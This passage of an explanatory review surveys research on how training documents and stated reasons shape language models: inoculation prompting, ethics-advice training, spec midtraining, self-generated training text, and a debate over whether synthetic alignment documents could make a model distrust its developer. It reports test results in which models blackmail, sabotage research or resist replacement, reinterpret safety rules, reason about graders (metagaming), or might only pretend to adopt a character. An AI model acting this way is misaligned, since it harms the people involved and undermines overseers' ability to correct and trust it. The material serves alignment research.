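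They also trained Qwen to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers. If the prompt for these was "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to speak German as Bob too. If the prompt was "You are Alice", it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage of training, "You are Alice" gave no protection. The name explains nothing by itself, and it worked only after training had led the model to expect German from Alice. (In a similar test with capital letters, the name had a weaker effect.)

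So the model does need to understand the instruction, in the sense that the instruction must change what it predicts will come next. The experiments give no sign that the model also dismissed the behaviour as something it did on request. If it had, a request for the opposite should not have revived the false answers or the Hitler persona.

The formula could fit almost any result after the fact if one assumed the right values of p and h·h′. The evidence for it is stronger where researchers measured these factors separately, as Wichers and colleagues did with elicitation before training and Kwon and colleagues did with internal states.

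The notice on false documents probably did little to make the text less surprising to the model or to lower the overlap with ordinary questions. If a developer began the ten commissioned articles with an honest account of why they exist, that account too would reduce what the model learns only to the extent that it did one of these things. Even then, the model might still claim the trait whenever a prompt mentioned commissioned articles, whereas a rational reader would treat that mention as a reason to doubt the claim.

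### Training on explained decisions

Developers also explain behaviour they do want. Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in three test scenarios that tempt an AI to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Some training sets used similar scenarios, and others used conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The rates below are averages over the three tests.

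| Training data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists temptation (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more discussion of ethics in the answers | About 3% |
| The same approach with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the last round of rewriting | 19% |

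The first two training sets both showed the assistant making the right choice. To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote them an extra instruction, such as to be transparent and respect social norms, and removed it before training. This reverses the order of inoculation prompting. Without the instruction that would have made the good answers expected, the model being trained had to learn to give them in response to ordinary prompts.

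Kutasov and colleagues also report that adding an instruction to be ruthless before very well-behaved training answers reduced misalignment further. The formula of Wichers and colleagues predicts this, because the instruction widens the gap between what the model would do and what the training answer shows.

The advice conversations are the better evidence for broad learning. In the training data, a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, while in the tests the AI has tools and must decide for itself what to do. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older, wider assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in quite different situations.

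It's less certain that the reasons caused the results. The improved answers may have been better in other ways. In the last step of writing the advice, Claude revised each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. That could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it. The researchers checked that the number of transcripts didn't explain the results, but a stricter test would compare identical decisions with and without their explanations.

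They also trained models on documents about the constitution. Some documents describe what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, some describe what Claude tends to be like, and some describe what Claude prefers. Models learned the content better from each kind than from chats with the same information. Training on a large set of such documents, together with stories that narrate an AI character's reasons for acting well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one test. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered.

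### Different reasons for the same preferences

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) separated reasons from behaviour more cleanly. A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. In this method, a model trains first on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the thinking behind it, and then on sample conversations.

The researchers wrote two specs for the same preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then finetuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic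 and cultural questions. Models trained only on the spec documents, without the cheese conversations, showed the corresponding values less strongly.

Since the conversations were the same, the documents must have changed what the models learned from them. The documents may have made a model's internal state when processing "I prefer cream cheese" more similar to its states for affordable goods in one case, and for American goods in the other. The same update would then affect answers to different questions in each case. This resembles what the random tags did in the experiments on implicit meta-learning, but Li and colleagues did not measure gradients or internal states in this test.

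They then wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The sample conversations were short, while in the tests the model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to do harm.

| Model | Before | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents and conversations |
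|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. With up to 80,000 conversations, however, training Qwen3-32B on written reasoning alone worked about as well, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero. Li and colleagues therefore warn that the documents may add little when a developer does a lot of later training on reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, the effects of documents about aligned and misaligned AI also mostly faded after such training.

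A further comparison tested whether explanations work better than more detailed instructions. Three specs contained the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added many subrules, matching the length of the explanations. Both additions improved behaviour, but explanations were better at reducing one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

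Training on reasons has often done better than training on behaviour alone, but it isn't always necessary. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up study on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, found that finetuning on chats could also instil traits that persisted in unfamiliar situations.

### Reasons that shape an update and reasoning at inference

The instruction in inoculation prompting affects how far an update spreads to other prompts, while the documents about cheese affect where it spreads. In both cases, the model can answer without giving a reason. It can choose the cheaper painting without considering affordability, just as it can answer in English without recalling an earlier instruction to speak Spanish.

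A reasoning disposition is different because the model reasons at inference and can apply that reasoning to a case the training data never covered. Kutasov and colleagues give an example from the blackmail scenario. Before training on the advice conversations, models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area and appealed to their assigned goal. In the example from after training, the model listed five options, rejected blackmail as unethical, and accepted its own shutdown as a legitimate company decision.

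The model seems to have learned a habit of weighing options, but its written reasoning may not have changed the decision. Training might have directly made blackmail less likely, with the model then writing reasons to fit its choice. The researchers could test this by making the model act without writing anything first. If it behaved just as well, the habit of reasoning would not be needed to explain the improvement. The drop in reinterpreted rules is better evidence that the reasoning changed, because reinterpreting rules in this way is itself bad reasoning.

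None of this training taught a model to consider who wrote a text and why. Teaching that seems achievable, though, because training on 3 million tokens of advice to other people changed how a model itself acted. A model trained on examples of people tracing claims to their sources might likewise learn to do this. It could then discount the ten articles if they appeared in a prompt. If it had only seen them in training, it would still have to recall where the claim came from.

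### What Claude's agreement proves

A model trained on reasons will often repeat and endorse them. Anthropic gives reasons throughout Claude's constitution because it thinks explanations make good values more likely to develop in training. But Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that Anthropic got things right.

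The developer is rationally discounting its own model's endorsement. Suppose training on the constitution would lead Claude to endorse it with probability 0.95 if its approach is sound and 0.9 if it is seriously flawed. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so someone who gave the approach a 50% chance of being sound would move to only about 51% on hearing that Claude agrees. Disagreement would be more informative, since its likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 would lower the probability to 33%.

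The arguments in the constitution can still be good. A reader who learns that a developer commissioned an article should give less weight to the developer's word, but she can check the article's arguments for herself. Claude can check arguments too, but training on an argument may also change how convincing Claude finds it, so Claude's assessment would be better evidence if it came before the training.

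## Letting the model judge a document before it is trained on it

A model can assess a document before being trained on it if the training program first puts the document in a prompt. The model can then write out its conclusions, and if the program uses that output to choose or produce the training text, the model's judgement affects what it learns. Researchers have built several systems like this, mostly to make models more accurate or easier to update.

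### Training on what the model judges true

A model that can't recall how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may still work it out when the prompt gives the years of his birth and death. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, used this ability to relate statements to each other as a source of training text. Their method has four steps:

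1. Give the model a seed document and ask it for statements that follow from the seed and statements that contradict it.
2. Ask the model whether each statement is true, including the seed, and record the probability it gives to "true".
3. Consider every way of labelling the statements true or false, and discard the inconsistent ones. If the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false. From the rest, choose the labelling with the highest product of probabilities.
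4. Finetune the model on the statements labelled true.

One of their examples is the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom. With this claim as the seed, an implication is that the UK is famous for country music, and a contradiction is that country music originated in the United States. Suppose the model gives the seed, implication and contradiction probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 (invented for the example). Five of the eight ways to label the three statements true or false are consistent.

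| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018 |
| False | True | True | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108 |
| False | True | False | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.012 |
| False | False | True | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252 |
| False | False | False | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.028 |

The fourth labelling wins, so the model trains only on the statement about the United States. The seed would have passed if it had been judged alone. The generated statements can lower a seed's chances but never raise them, because a false seed leaves every other statement free to take its likelier label.

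The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. On a set of true and false claims, the model's accuracy rose from 71.7% with ordinary prompting to 83.5% after training on 586 statements that the model itself had written and checked. Without the consistency step, accuracy reached 77.5%. The share of contradictory pairs in which the model called both claims true also fell, from 34.4% to 19.2%.

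They also used the method to add new facts, then asked the model questions that required combining a new fact with other knowledge. With ten new facts, the model answered 0.7% of these questions correctly after ordinary finetuning and 41.7% after the best version of the method. With a thousand facts, the scores were 4.1% and 15.4%. In a test of the reversal curse, accuracy on reversed questions about celebrities and their parents rose from 2.2% to 48.3%.

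The model can reject a seed only if the researchers don't assume the seed is true. When they add new facts or use a trusted source, they assume the seed is true and discard only the generated statements that conflict with it. A developer who treated the ten commissioned articles this way would also train the model on their implications.

If the seed is left open, the model might reject the claim that it always tells users when it is unsure, because it gives a low probability to an implication such as "this model never states a wrong answer confidently". But the rejection would come from a conflict with what the model already believes, as it did when models rejected the cubic law of gravity, and the method doesn't include any check on who wrote the seed or why.

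The model does all of its judging in the first three steps, at inference. Finetuning then raises the probability of whatever text it is given, even if a bug has swapped the labels. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the same techniques could be used to train a model on false claims that are consistent with each other.

### Rewarding a model for useful training text

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write better training text for itself. Their system, SEAL, gives Qwen2.5-7B a short factual passage and prompts it for a list of implications, which they call a self-edit. SEAL finetunes a copy of the model on the self-edit, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

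The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. For each passage, the researchers kept the self-edit that produced the best score, and they finetuned the original model to write more like the ones they kept. They ran this loop twice, then tested the model on new passages. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
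|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With the model's own implications, before the loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With the model's own implications, after the loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Some of this gain comes from the form of the text. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite each passage in several ways, it scored 49.4% before reinforcement learning and 55.6% after two rounds.

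In a separate experiment with small visual puzzles, the model chose settings for its own finetuning, including the learning rate (η in the update formula). After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test had only eight puzzles, all selected because they were known to be solvable with good settings.

A model that sets η could in principle discount a document by choosing a very small step for it. SEAL does not reward this, because the reward depends on how well the model answers questions about the passage, and answers count as correct if they match it. If the passage is false, the reward still favours text that makes the falsehood easy to learn. Using this loop on the commissioned articles would teach the model to write more effective versions of them.

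SEAL can also cause forgetting. When the researchers applied self-edits one after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, because the reward did not penalise this. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that measures each edit's effect and rejects or scales down edits that would do too much damage. This protects what the model has already learned, whether or not it is accurate. Without such protection, a model that had learned about the commission in one edit might lose that information in a later edit but keep the claim.

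In principle, a model could direct much more of the process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit broadly enough to include any code that changes the model's weights or how it works at inference. But its experiments and SEAL limit the model to writing training data and choosing settings.

### Telling a memory what to keep

In *Tell Me What To Learn*, Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) let a user give the instruction. They built on MemoryLLM, a version of Llama 3 with a separate memory. MemoryLLM processes each document and saves the internal states of the last 256 tokens at every layer. When someone later asks a question, the model retrieves some of these states and uses them as if they came before the question.

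Bennett and colleagues put an instruction before the document so that the instruction can influence the states the model saves. They then trained the model on sequences of documents and instructions, followed by questions about what it should have learned and ignored. After this training, the weights stay fixed, so a new document changes only the memory.

In one test, each document listed several false facts, such as "Angola is in Antarctica." An instruction might ask the model to learn only the facts about continents, or to copy the document's format and ignore its facts. The researchers tested the model on categories that no instruction had targeted in training. The table compares four systems on facts they should have learned, where the correct answer is the one in the document, and facts they should have ignored, where the correct answer is the original one.

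| System | Facts to learn | Facts to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM without the new training | 81.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3 finetuned on the task, with documents and instructions in the prompt | 79.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 with its own written notes in the prompt | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| The instructed memory | 95.8% | 77.4% |

The instructed memory did best overall, but the system with written notes was better at ignoring facts. To make a note, the model writes down whether to keep or drop each fact in the document, then stores only the ones it kept. A person could check these written decisions.

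The instructed memory makes its selection when it stores a document. When the researchers removed the training signal from the storing step, so that the model could only learn to use its memories differently, nearly all of the improvement disappeared. Most of it would have remained if it came from selective retrieval, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered as an explanation for the effect of random tags.

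Here the user chooses what to learn, and the model carries out that choice in a forward pass, without a gradient step on the document. Bennett and colleagues also tried letting a model make the choice. In one test, the user shared preferences and ended each conversation by hinting at why, and a separate Llama 3 model wrote the instruction. The memory then gave the answer that fitted the relevant preference 92.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the researchers supplied the instruction. In 8.2% of cases, up from 4.6%, it used preferences that it should have ignored.

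This depended on a prompt that specified what a good instruction looks like. With a generic prompt, the model tended to write instructions to remember everything. The instructions in these tests selected what to remember by topic or format, so the tests don't show whether a model could follow an instruction to store a claim only as something its developer says.

### "X" and "the developer says X"

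Suppose a training program shows a model the ten commissioned articles and the developer's request for them, then asks it to write down what it has learned. A credulous model writes "This model always tells users when it is unsure," while a more careful one writes "The developer says that this model always tells users when it is unsure." The program then finetunes each model on the sentence it wrote.

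The formula for the output layer shows what each version would train into the model. For the word "always", we apply ten updates with the same step size and starting probability as in the earlier example. We assume that the model's state just before "always" in the plain sentence has a dot product of 0.9 with its state when a user asks about the trait. The opening words of the attributed sentence change the state before "always" by an unknown amount, so the table gives two possibilities for that sentence.

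| Training sentence | Dot product with the state on the question | Probability of "always" on the question after ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 44% |
| Attributed, if the opening words change the state a little | 0.6 | 19% |
| Attributed, if they change it a lot | 0.2 | 4.4% |

Training on the attributed sentence also makes "says" more likely after "the developer", so the model learns what the developer claims. But the attributed sentence contains all the words of the plain one, and training makes those words more likely too. The updates would be the same whether the model added the attribution because it judged the articles to be weak evidence or copied it from somewhere else.

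*Negation Neglect* suggests that the placement of such words matters. After training on documents that repeatedly warned that their central claim was false, a large Qwen model's average rate of belief rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% without the warnings. Models recognised the claims as false when the same documents were in the prompt. They mostly learned the negation correctly when it was part of the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". An attribution should therefore be in the same sentence as the claim, though it may protect less well than a negation because "the developer says" does not contradict the claim.

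The model could instead write the answer it should give later: "My developer has said that I tell users when I'm unsure, but I don't know of an independent test." If the program pairs this with the user's question, the updates strengthen the discounted answer directly, so the model doesn't need to recall the commission and connect it with the claim. However, this helps only with the questions the model thinks of. A user who asks how carefully to check the model's answers might still get a reply based on the undiscounted claim.

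When the model writes one sentence about all ten articles, it also counts the commission only once, as the rational reader does. The training program can undo this by repeating the sentence. Akyürek and colleagues, for instance, usually trained on their statements for 30 epochs, or passes through the data.

Another option is to record each document's source and judge the document later. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives documents identifiers and trains a model to follow an answer with the identifier of the document that supports it. A model that could do this reliably could use the identifier as a starting point for working out who wrote the document.

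Pretraining pipelines already include a similar stage. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model reasons about the purpose of a web document before rewriting it as training text for other models. The rewriting is meant to make the text clearer, but a developer could use the same stage to add attributions. A developer who commissioned articles to instil a trait would have little reason to add them, since a model that learns "the developer says X" may be less likely to do X.

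Reinforcement learning is a more general way for a model's reasoning to affect its weights, because it reinforces the model's own outputs. Zweiger and colleagues used it to raise accuracy from 39.7% to 47.0%.

### When the model's judgement is wrong

A model that screens its own training documents judges them by its current beliefs, so it can reject a document that would correct a false belief. Suppose it assigns probability 0.95 to the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, and the seed document correctly gives 350°F. The model assigns the seed a probability of 0.05 and generates the contradicting claim of 450°F, which it assigns 0.95. Accepting the seed scores 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and rejecting it scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the model discards the correct document and trains further on the false claim.

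The scoring rule also makes the model overconfident. Its original odds against the correction were 19:1, but the rule counts that belief twice, so the ratio of the two products is 361:1. The reader who treated ten commissioned articles as independent made the same error.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a simplified version of their method can't make a model worse at a question, but these conditions require the model to be fairly accurate already. Suppose the model answers the question correctly 40% of the time, and at least 80% of the related answers it writes as seeds are right. The proof then applies only if seeing a correct seed raises the model's accuracy on the question to at least 0.4/0.8 = 50% on average. If only 30% of the seeds were guaranteed to be right, the required accuracy would be 133%, so the proof could not apply.

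The model can also make mistakes when it draws out implications. In a check by hand, 78% of the implications that the model wrote for new facts were plausible, but only 30% strictly followed. When told that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, it concluded that he was born in Finland. A model might make a similar mistake by inferring from the commission that it lacks the trait.

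Models also make mistakes about sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model consistently favoured trustworthy documents over untrustworthy ones in its prompt, though models that reason before answering did much better. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions after reading a prediction from a source described as correct 0% of the time. They still shifted towards the predicted option, even though the description meant it was wrong.

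Using a different model as the judge might not help much, because *The SMeL Test* also found that models of different families and sizes rank sources in roughly the same way. Deleting every suspect document might leave the model unprepared for promotional claims about AI, just as, according to *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a model trained without unsafe text may be unable to handle unsafe inputs.

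A developer can ensure that corrections pass the model's check by treating documents from trusted sources as true, as Akyürek and colleagues do when they update a model. If the developer counts itself as a trusted source, the articles it commissions will pass too.

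## Whether a capable model could later see through documents about itself

If a developer skips such screening and trains a sufficiently capable model on the ten commissioned articles, the model might later work out that its developer planted them. Alexandre Variengien argues in *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post from June 2026, that this discovery could turn a model against its developer. The post discusses synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, such as those of Tice and colleagues and those Anthropic uses for Claude. Variengien thinks such documents may work well on moderately capable models but fail, in ways that are hard to notice, once models know a great deal about their own situation.

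### How the documents might backfire

Language models are good at inferring how a text was written. Variengien expects them to identify the synthetic stories easily, because a language model wrote them and nothing else in the training data refers to them. A well-known novel, by contrast, is accompanied by reviews, quotations and parodies. A model may also detect gaps where its developer has removed text.

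Any character the model develops must be compatible with these discoveries, and its training data already contains one that is. In a familiar kind of story, parents raise a child on a false picture of the world. The child finds out, comes to resent them, breaks free and fights to liberate others. *The Matrix* has a similar plot. A model that identified with this character would probably be inclined to scheme against its developer.

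The argument combines four claims:

1. A model can tell that the documents are fabricated.
2. Training on them leaves a trace of this in the weights.
3. The assistant that later emerges can recall the documents, or infer that they existed, and connect them with what it believes about itself.
4. It responds by distrusting its developer.

If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. Variengien calls the argument speculative and concedes in the discussion that the evidence for it is weak. He still considers the stakes high enough to justify more research.

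The claims also cover three different things a model might do: recognise a type of document, recall that a particular belief came from such a document, and change its conduct as a result. Evidence that a model can do one of these is not evidence that it can do the others.

### Recognising a fabricated document

Models can already recognise many synthetic documents when asked. The Llama model often rated Slocum and colleagues' training documents as nearly as synthetic as documents that began with a warning that they were synthetic. Making such documents look natural is also hard. The researchers revised their documents partly to remove signs of machine writing, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated the revised documents as more likely to be synthetic.

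In both cases, though, the document was in the prompt, and a model may not assess realism at all while it trains.

After synthetic document finetuning, the models also rated the documents on their own subject as more realistic than the original Llama had. For some of the more plausible claims, they rated them as more realistic than ordinary web pages. This may be because training makes such text more probable under the model, so it no longer looks unusual. In this experiment, the finetuned models were worse at spotting the documents than the original model, whereas Variengien's argument depends on their being better.

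A model could also recognise a document as machine-written without knowing why it was written. One commenter on the post points out that developers use synthetic text for many purposes, such as teaching models about machine-learning papers. Even without synthetic text, the training data depends on what text is available, how good it is and how much computing power the developer has. So it is unclear why a model would expect its training data to look a certain way, or feel deceived when it doesn't.

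Variengien replies that text written to improve a skill does not interfere with the model's picture of the world, whereas stories about AI do. But a model could draw this distinction only by working out what each document was for. A rational reader who knew only that a language model wrote the ten articles would have little reason to discount them, since developers also generate accurate documents. Her reason to discount them is that the developer would have commissioned them whether or not they were true.

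### What the weights retain

Variengien cites the random-tag experiments as evidence that models absorb text differently depending on its apparent quality. A commenter objected that this evidence was out of date, because Slocum and colleagues had found that a source's apparent reliability made little difference. Variengien answered that the experiments differ in scale. The alignment documents come to about 11 billion tokens, 550 times the 20 million that Slocum and colleagues used for each fact, and the random-tag experiments probably used only about 2 million. Larger models might also come to represent synthetic documents about AI the way Llama represents claims that contradict basic science, although within the model families tested so far, larger models believed implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

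There is better evidence that a model's weights retain a trace of when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave random aliases to 16,000 famous people and divided them into six groups. They finetuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on questions and answers about each group in turn, with five passes per group. Afterwards, they asked the model a new kind of question, such as what an alias means, and recorded its internal states.

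The researchers averaged these states over each group and projected the averages onto a suitable plane. The six points lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. The lines from four separate runs were nearly parallel, although each run used different aliases. The researchers infer that the direction probably existed in the model before finetuning.

They also trained linear probes to tell which stage an alias came from, and tested the probes on aliases not used to train them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in each of these tests.

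| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe distinguishing the first group from the sixth | Over 90% |
| The same test after 30 more passes through all the groups mixed together | About 63% |
| Probe identifying which of two stages contained a particular training question | About 60% |
| The model's own answer about which of two stages an alias came from, after finetuning on that task | About 80% |

The signal seems to reflect how recently and how much the model trained on a subject. When the researchers trained on one of the groups again, its average moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Training on a group for fifteen passes instead of five also moved it in that direction. Differences in the model's confidence or in the size of its internal states did not fully explain the signal. The signal persisted through mixed training, in which keeping the groups apart did not help the model. The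 researchers suggest that gradient descent may put no pressure on a model to remove a distinction that does no harm.

Individual documents left a much weaker trace. To test this, the researchers included every alias in two stages but asked different questions about it in each. The probe was then right only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it did no better than chance. A model trained on the ten articles might retain some information about when it learned of the trait, but little about which article contained which statement.

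Krasheninnikov and colleagues had to finetune the model before it could report the training stage of an alias, and they don't claim that models use the signal in ordinary inference. The random tags, by contrast, changed what a model internalised without extra training to use them. The recency experiments also used artificial data and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

Even if a model could use the signal, knowing when it learned something would tell it only a little about the source. Suppose a fifth of a model's beliefs about itself come from a late stage of documents chosen by its developer, so the prior odds that a given belief does are 1:4. If the model can tell early from late 80% of the time, a belief that seems late has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds to 1:1, a probability of 50%. At the 63% accuracy that remained after mixed training, the ratio would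 be only 1.7 and the probability about 30%. Even a belief that did come from the late stage might come from accurate technical notes. If a developer spreads its documents throughout pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did for some of their models, there is no late stage to detect.

The signal could be more useful to a model that had already found one planted belief. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask whether such a model could then look for others it learned at about the same time. They also suggest that researchers could develop ways to make a planted belief look like one the model learned long ago.

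### Which self is there to object

Variengien assumes that the assistant can use what the model learned before it became an assistant. A commenter sees only two ways this could happen. The model could already understand its situation during pretraining or midtraining, which the commenter doesn't expect by default even from much more capable models. Or it could later recall the documents in rich detail and reason about them. By that point it would have trained on many other kinds of synthetic text and would have no obvious reason to single out the stories about AI. Those stories would also have served their purpose already if they gave the model a good starting point for reinforcement learning before it understood its situation.

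Variengien agrees that one of these conditions has to hold. A pretrained model has no settled character that could object to anything. But according to Variengien, it still represents real and synthetic documents differently, and the assistant's character, which emerges during post-training, uses these representations to reason about how its developer made it.

The same worry came up in an online discussion of model spec midtraining, in which Li and colleagues train a model on documents about its intended character. A reader argued that timing matters a great deal. If a model has no sense of identity yet, the easiest lesson to draw later is that it is the AI described in the documents. If it already understands its situation, it might instead conclude that its developers want to see certain traits and that it should pretend to have them for now.

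One of the researchers replied that by default they train a base model, which learns only afterwards that it is Llama. For the tests of blackmail and similar misconduct, they instead used models already trained as assistants, to see whether the method would help with models in actual use. The large drops in misconduct they report in those tests therefore come from the training order that worried the reader. These results don't rule out that the models were playing along, since a model that was playing along would also behave well.

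A model that only pretended to accept documents about itself might learn to perform the character they describe without adopting it. Slocum and colleagues' models similarly avoided adopting false claims when told to pretend, but they needed that explicit instruction.

The researcher also conceded that a capable enough model might later work out that some of the documents were synthetic, and suggested making them more realistic and varied. Judging by how Claude rated the revised documents, realism may be hard to achieve. If the documents did become realistic, the model would eventually discover a greater deception.

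### Recalling a document about oneself

A model can recall a long training document about itself. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a text of about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values Anthropic wanted it to have. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, reports that Weiss at first thought Claude might have made it up. He regenerated one response ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthesis. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said that most extracted versions were faithful, though not always completely accurate. Claude had also picked up the document's nickname within the company, the "soul doc".

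This is the kind of detailed recall the commenter had in mind, but of a single text that Anthropic wanted Claude to know well. Synthetic document finetuning spreads a claim over tens of thousands of different texts, and a model may retain the claim but be unable to reproduce any of them. A reader of the work on model spec midtraining doubted that those models could recite their spec, because the training documents only discuss it.

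A model must also link what it recalls of its training to a particular belief. Some of Slocum and colleagues' models could name the subject of their recent training, and they did so more accurately when another model, which didn't know the subject, questioned them over four turns. One model, asked about false information in its training, mentioned the approval of an ALS drug, which was the implanted subject. But this ability reflected how prominent the subject was, and models still could not pick out which of their beliefs researchers had implanted.

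Researchers have shown that a model can recall a document, but their experiments do not show a model tracing a particular belief back to the document that caused it. A model that can write out its reasoning might get further by combining the document's contents with general knowledge of how developers train models, but it would first have to ask where the belief came from.

### Reasoning about tests and graders

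Models have become more inclined to reason about their own situation during training, even when nobody intended it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies "metagaming", a model's reasoning about possible grading or monitoring that the scenario doesn't mention. For example, a model asked to fix a program might consider whether hidden tests will run after it finishes.

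The researchers examined part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make its o3 model more capable, before any safety training. They tested the model on scenarios that were designed to reveal misconduct and were not used in this training. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never wrote this on tests of engineering ability, but metagaming in general increased there too.

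In a scenario where the model could falsify records, metagaming became steadily more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The researchers think metagaming may be useful for earning reward, in which case training would tend to produce it in other capable models too. More recent training runs at OpenAI have also shown an increase.

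This is the closest these experiments come to showing a spontaneous habit of asking who set something up and why. That habit would be a natural starting point for asking the same about a training document. But the models were reasoning about a scenario in the prompt, which contained the relevant clues, and they developed the habit because guessing what a grader wants can help earn reward. Asking whether a belief about oneself came from a commissioned article would rarely help earn reward.

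Metagaming is also rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The true rates may be higher, because models can reason about oversight without writing it down. In the scenario with the records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses by the time OpenAI released o3. The researchers can't yet tell whether later training removed the reasoning or only stopped the model from expressing it.

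A model's suspicion can also be wrong. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from November 2025, reports that Google's Gemini 3 often assumed it was in a test when it wasn't, and treated its surroundings as invented. A model that calls almost everything fabricated can't use that judgement to tell planted documents from genuine ones. The post also reports that Gemini 3 could reliably reproduce a string that a benchmark's makers include in their files so that developers can keep them out of training data. Reproducing training text doesn't show that a model knows which of its beliefs came from that text.

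### From discovery to distrust

A model that correctly identified the commissioned articles would not have to turn against its developer. A rational reader who discovered the commission would trust the developer less about that one trait and might become more cautious about its other claims, but neither change implies resentment.

A test of Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to showing how a model responds to a document it knows shaped it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the results, and the online notes *Claude's Constitution* summarise them. Anthropic showed four models the full constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document. In all 25 responses, Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence and also pointed out that its endorsement was circular, since it had trained on the document it was judging. Claude Opus 4.6 raised this circularity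 in 13 of its 25 responses.

In this case, the more capable model recognised the problem more often and still endorsed the document. That counts somewhat against the idea that noticing one's training leads to distrust, although a model trained to endorse the constitution might endorse it whatever else it concluded. Mythos Preview also didn't have to uncover anything that Anthropic had hidden. The constitution was in the prompt, and in the preface to *Claude’s constitution* (2026), Anthropic explains to Claude, its intended main reader, that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

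The metagaming results also suggest that noticing a test needn't change a model's behavior in a consistent direction. In several of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended up about the same or higher.

One critic of the backfire argument thinks the risk is greater without the documents. The critic thinks a model with no particular starting character is more likely to resent later training than a model with a good starting character is to resent, on reflection, the documents that produced it. There is no direct evidence for this either. Variengien answers that if the documents did produce a distrustful character, it could be unusually hard to remove, since Tice and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived post-training. But in OpenAI's tests, most of the effects of such documents faded after training on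 reasoning, and a distrustful character might fade too.

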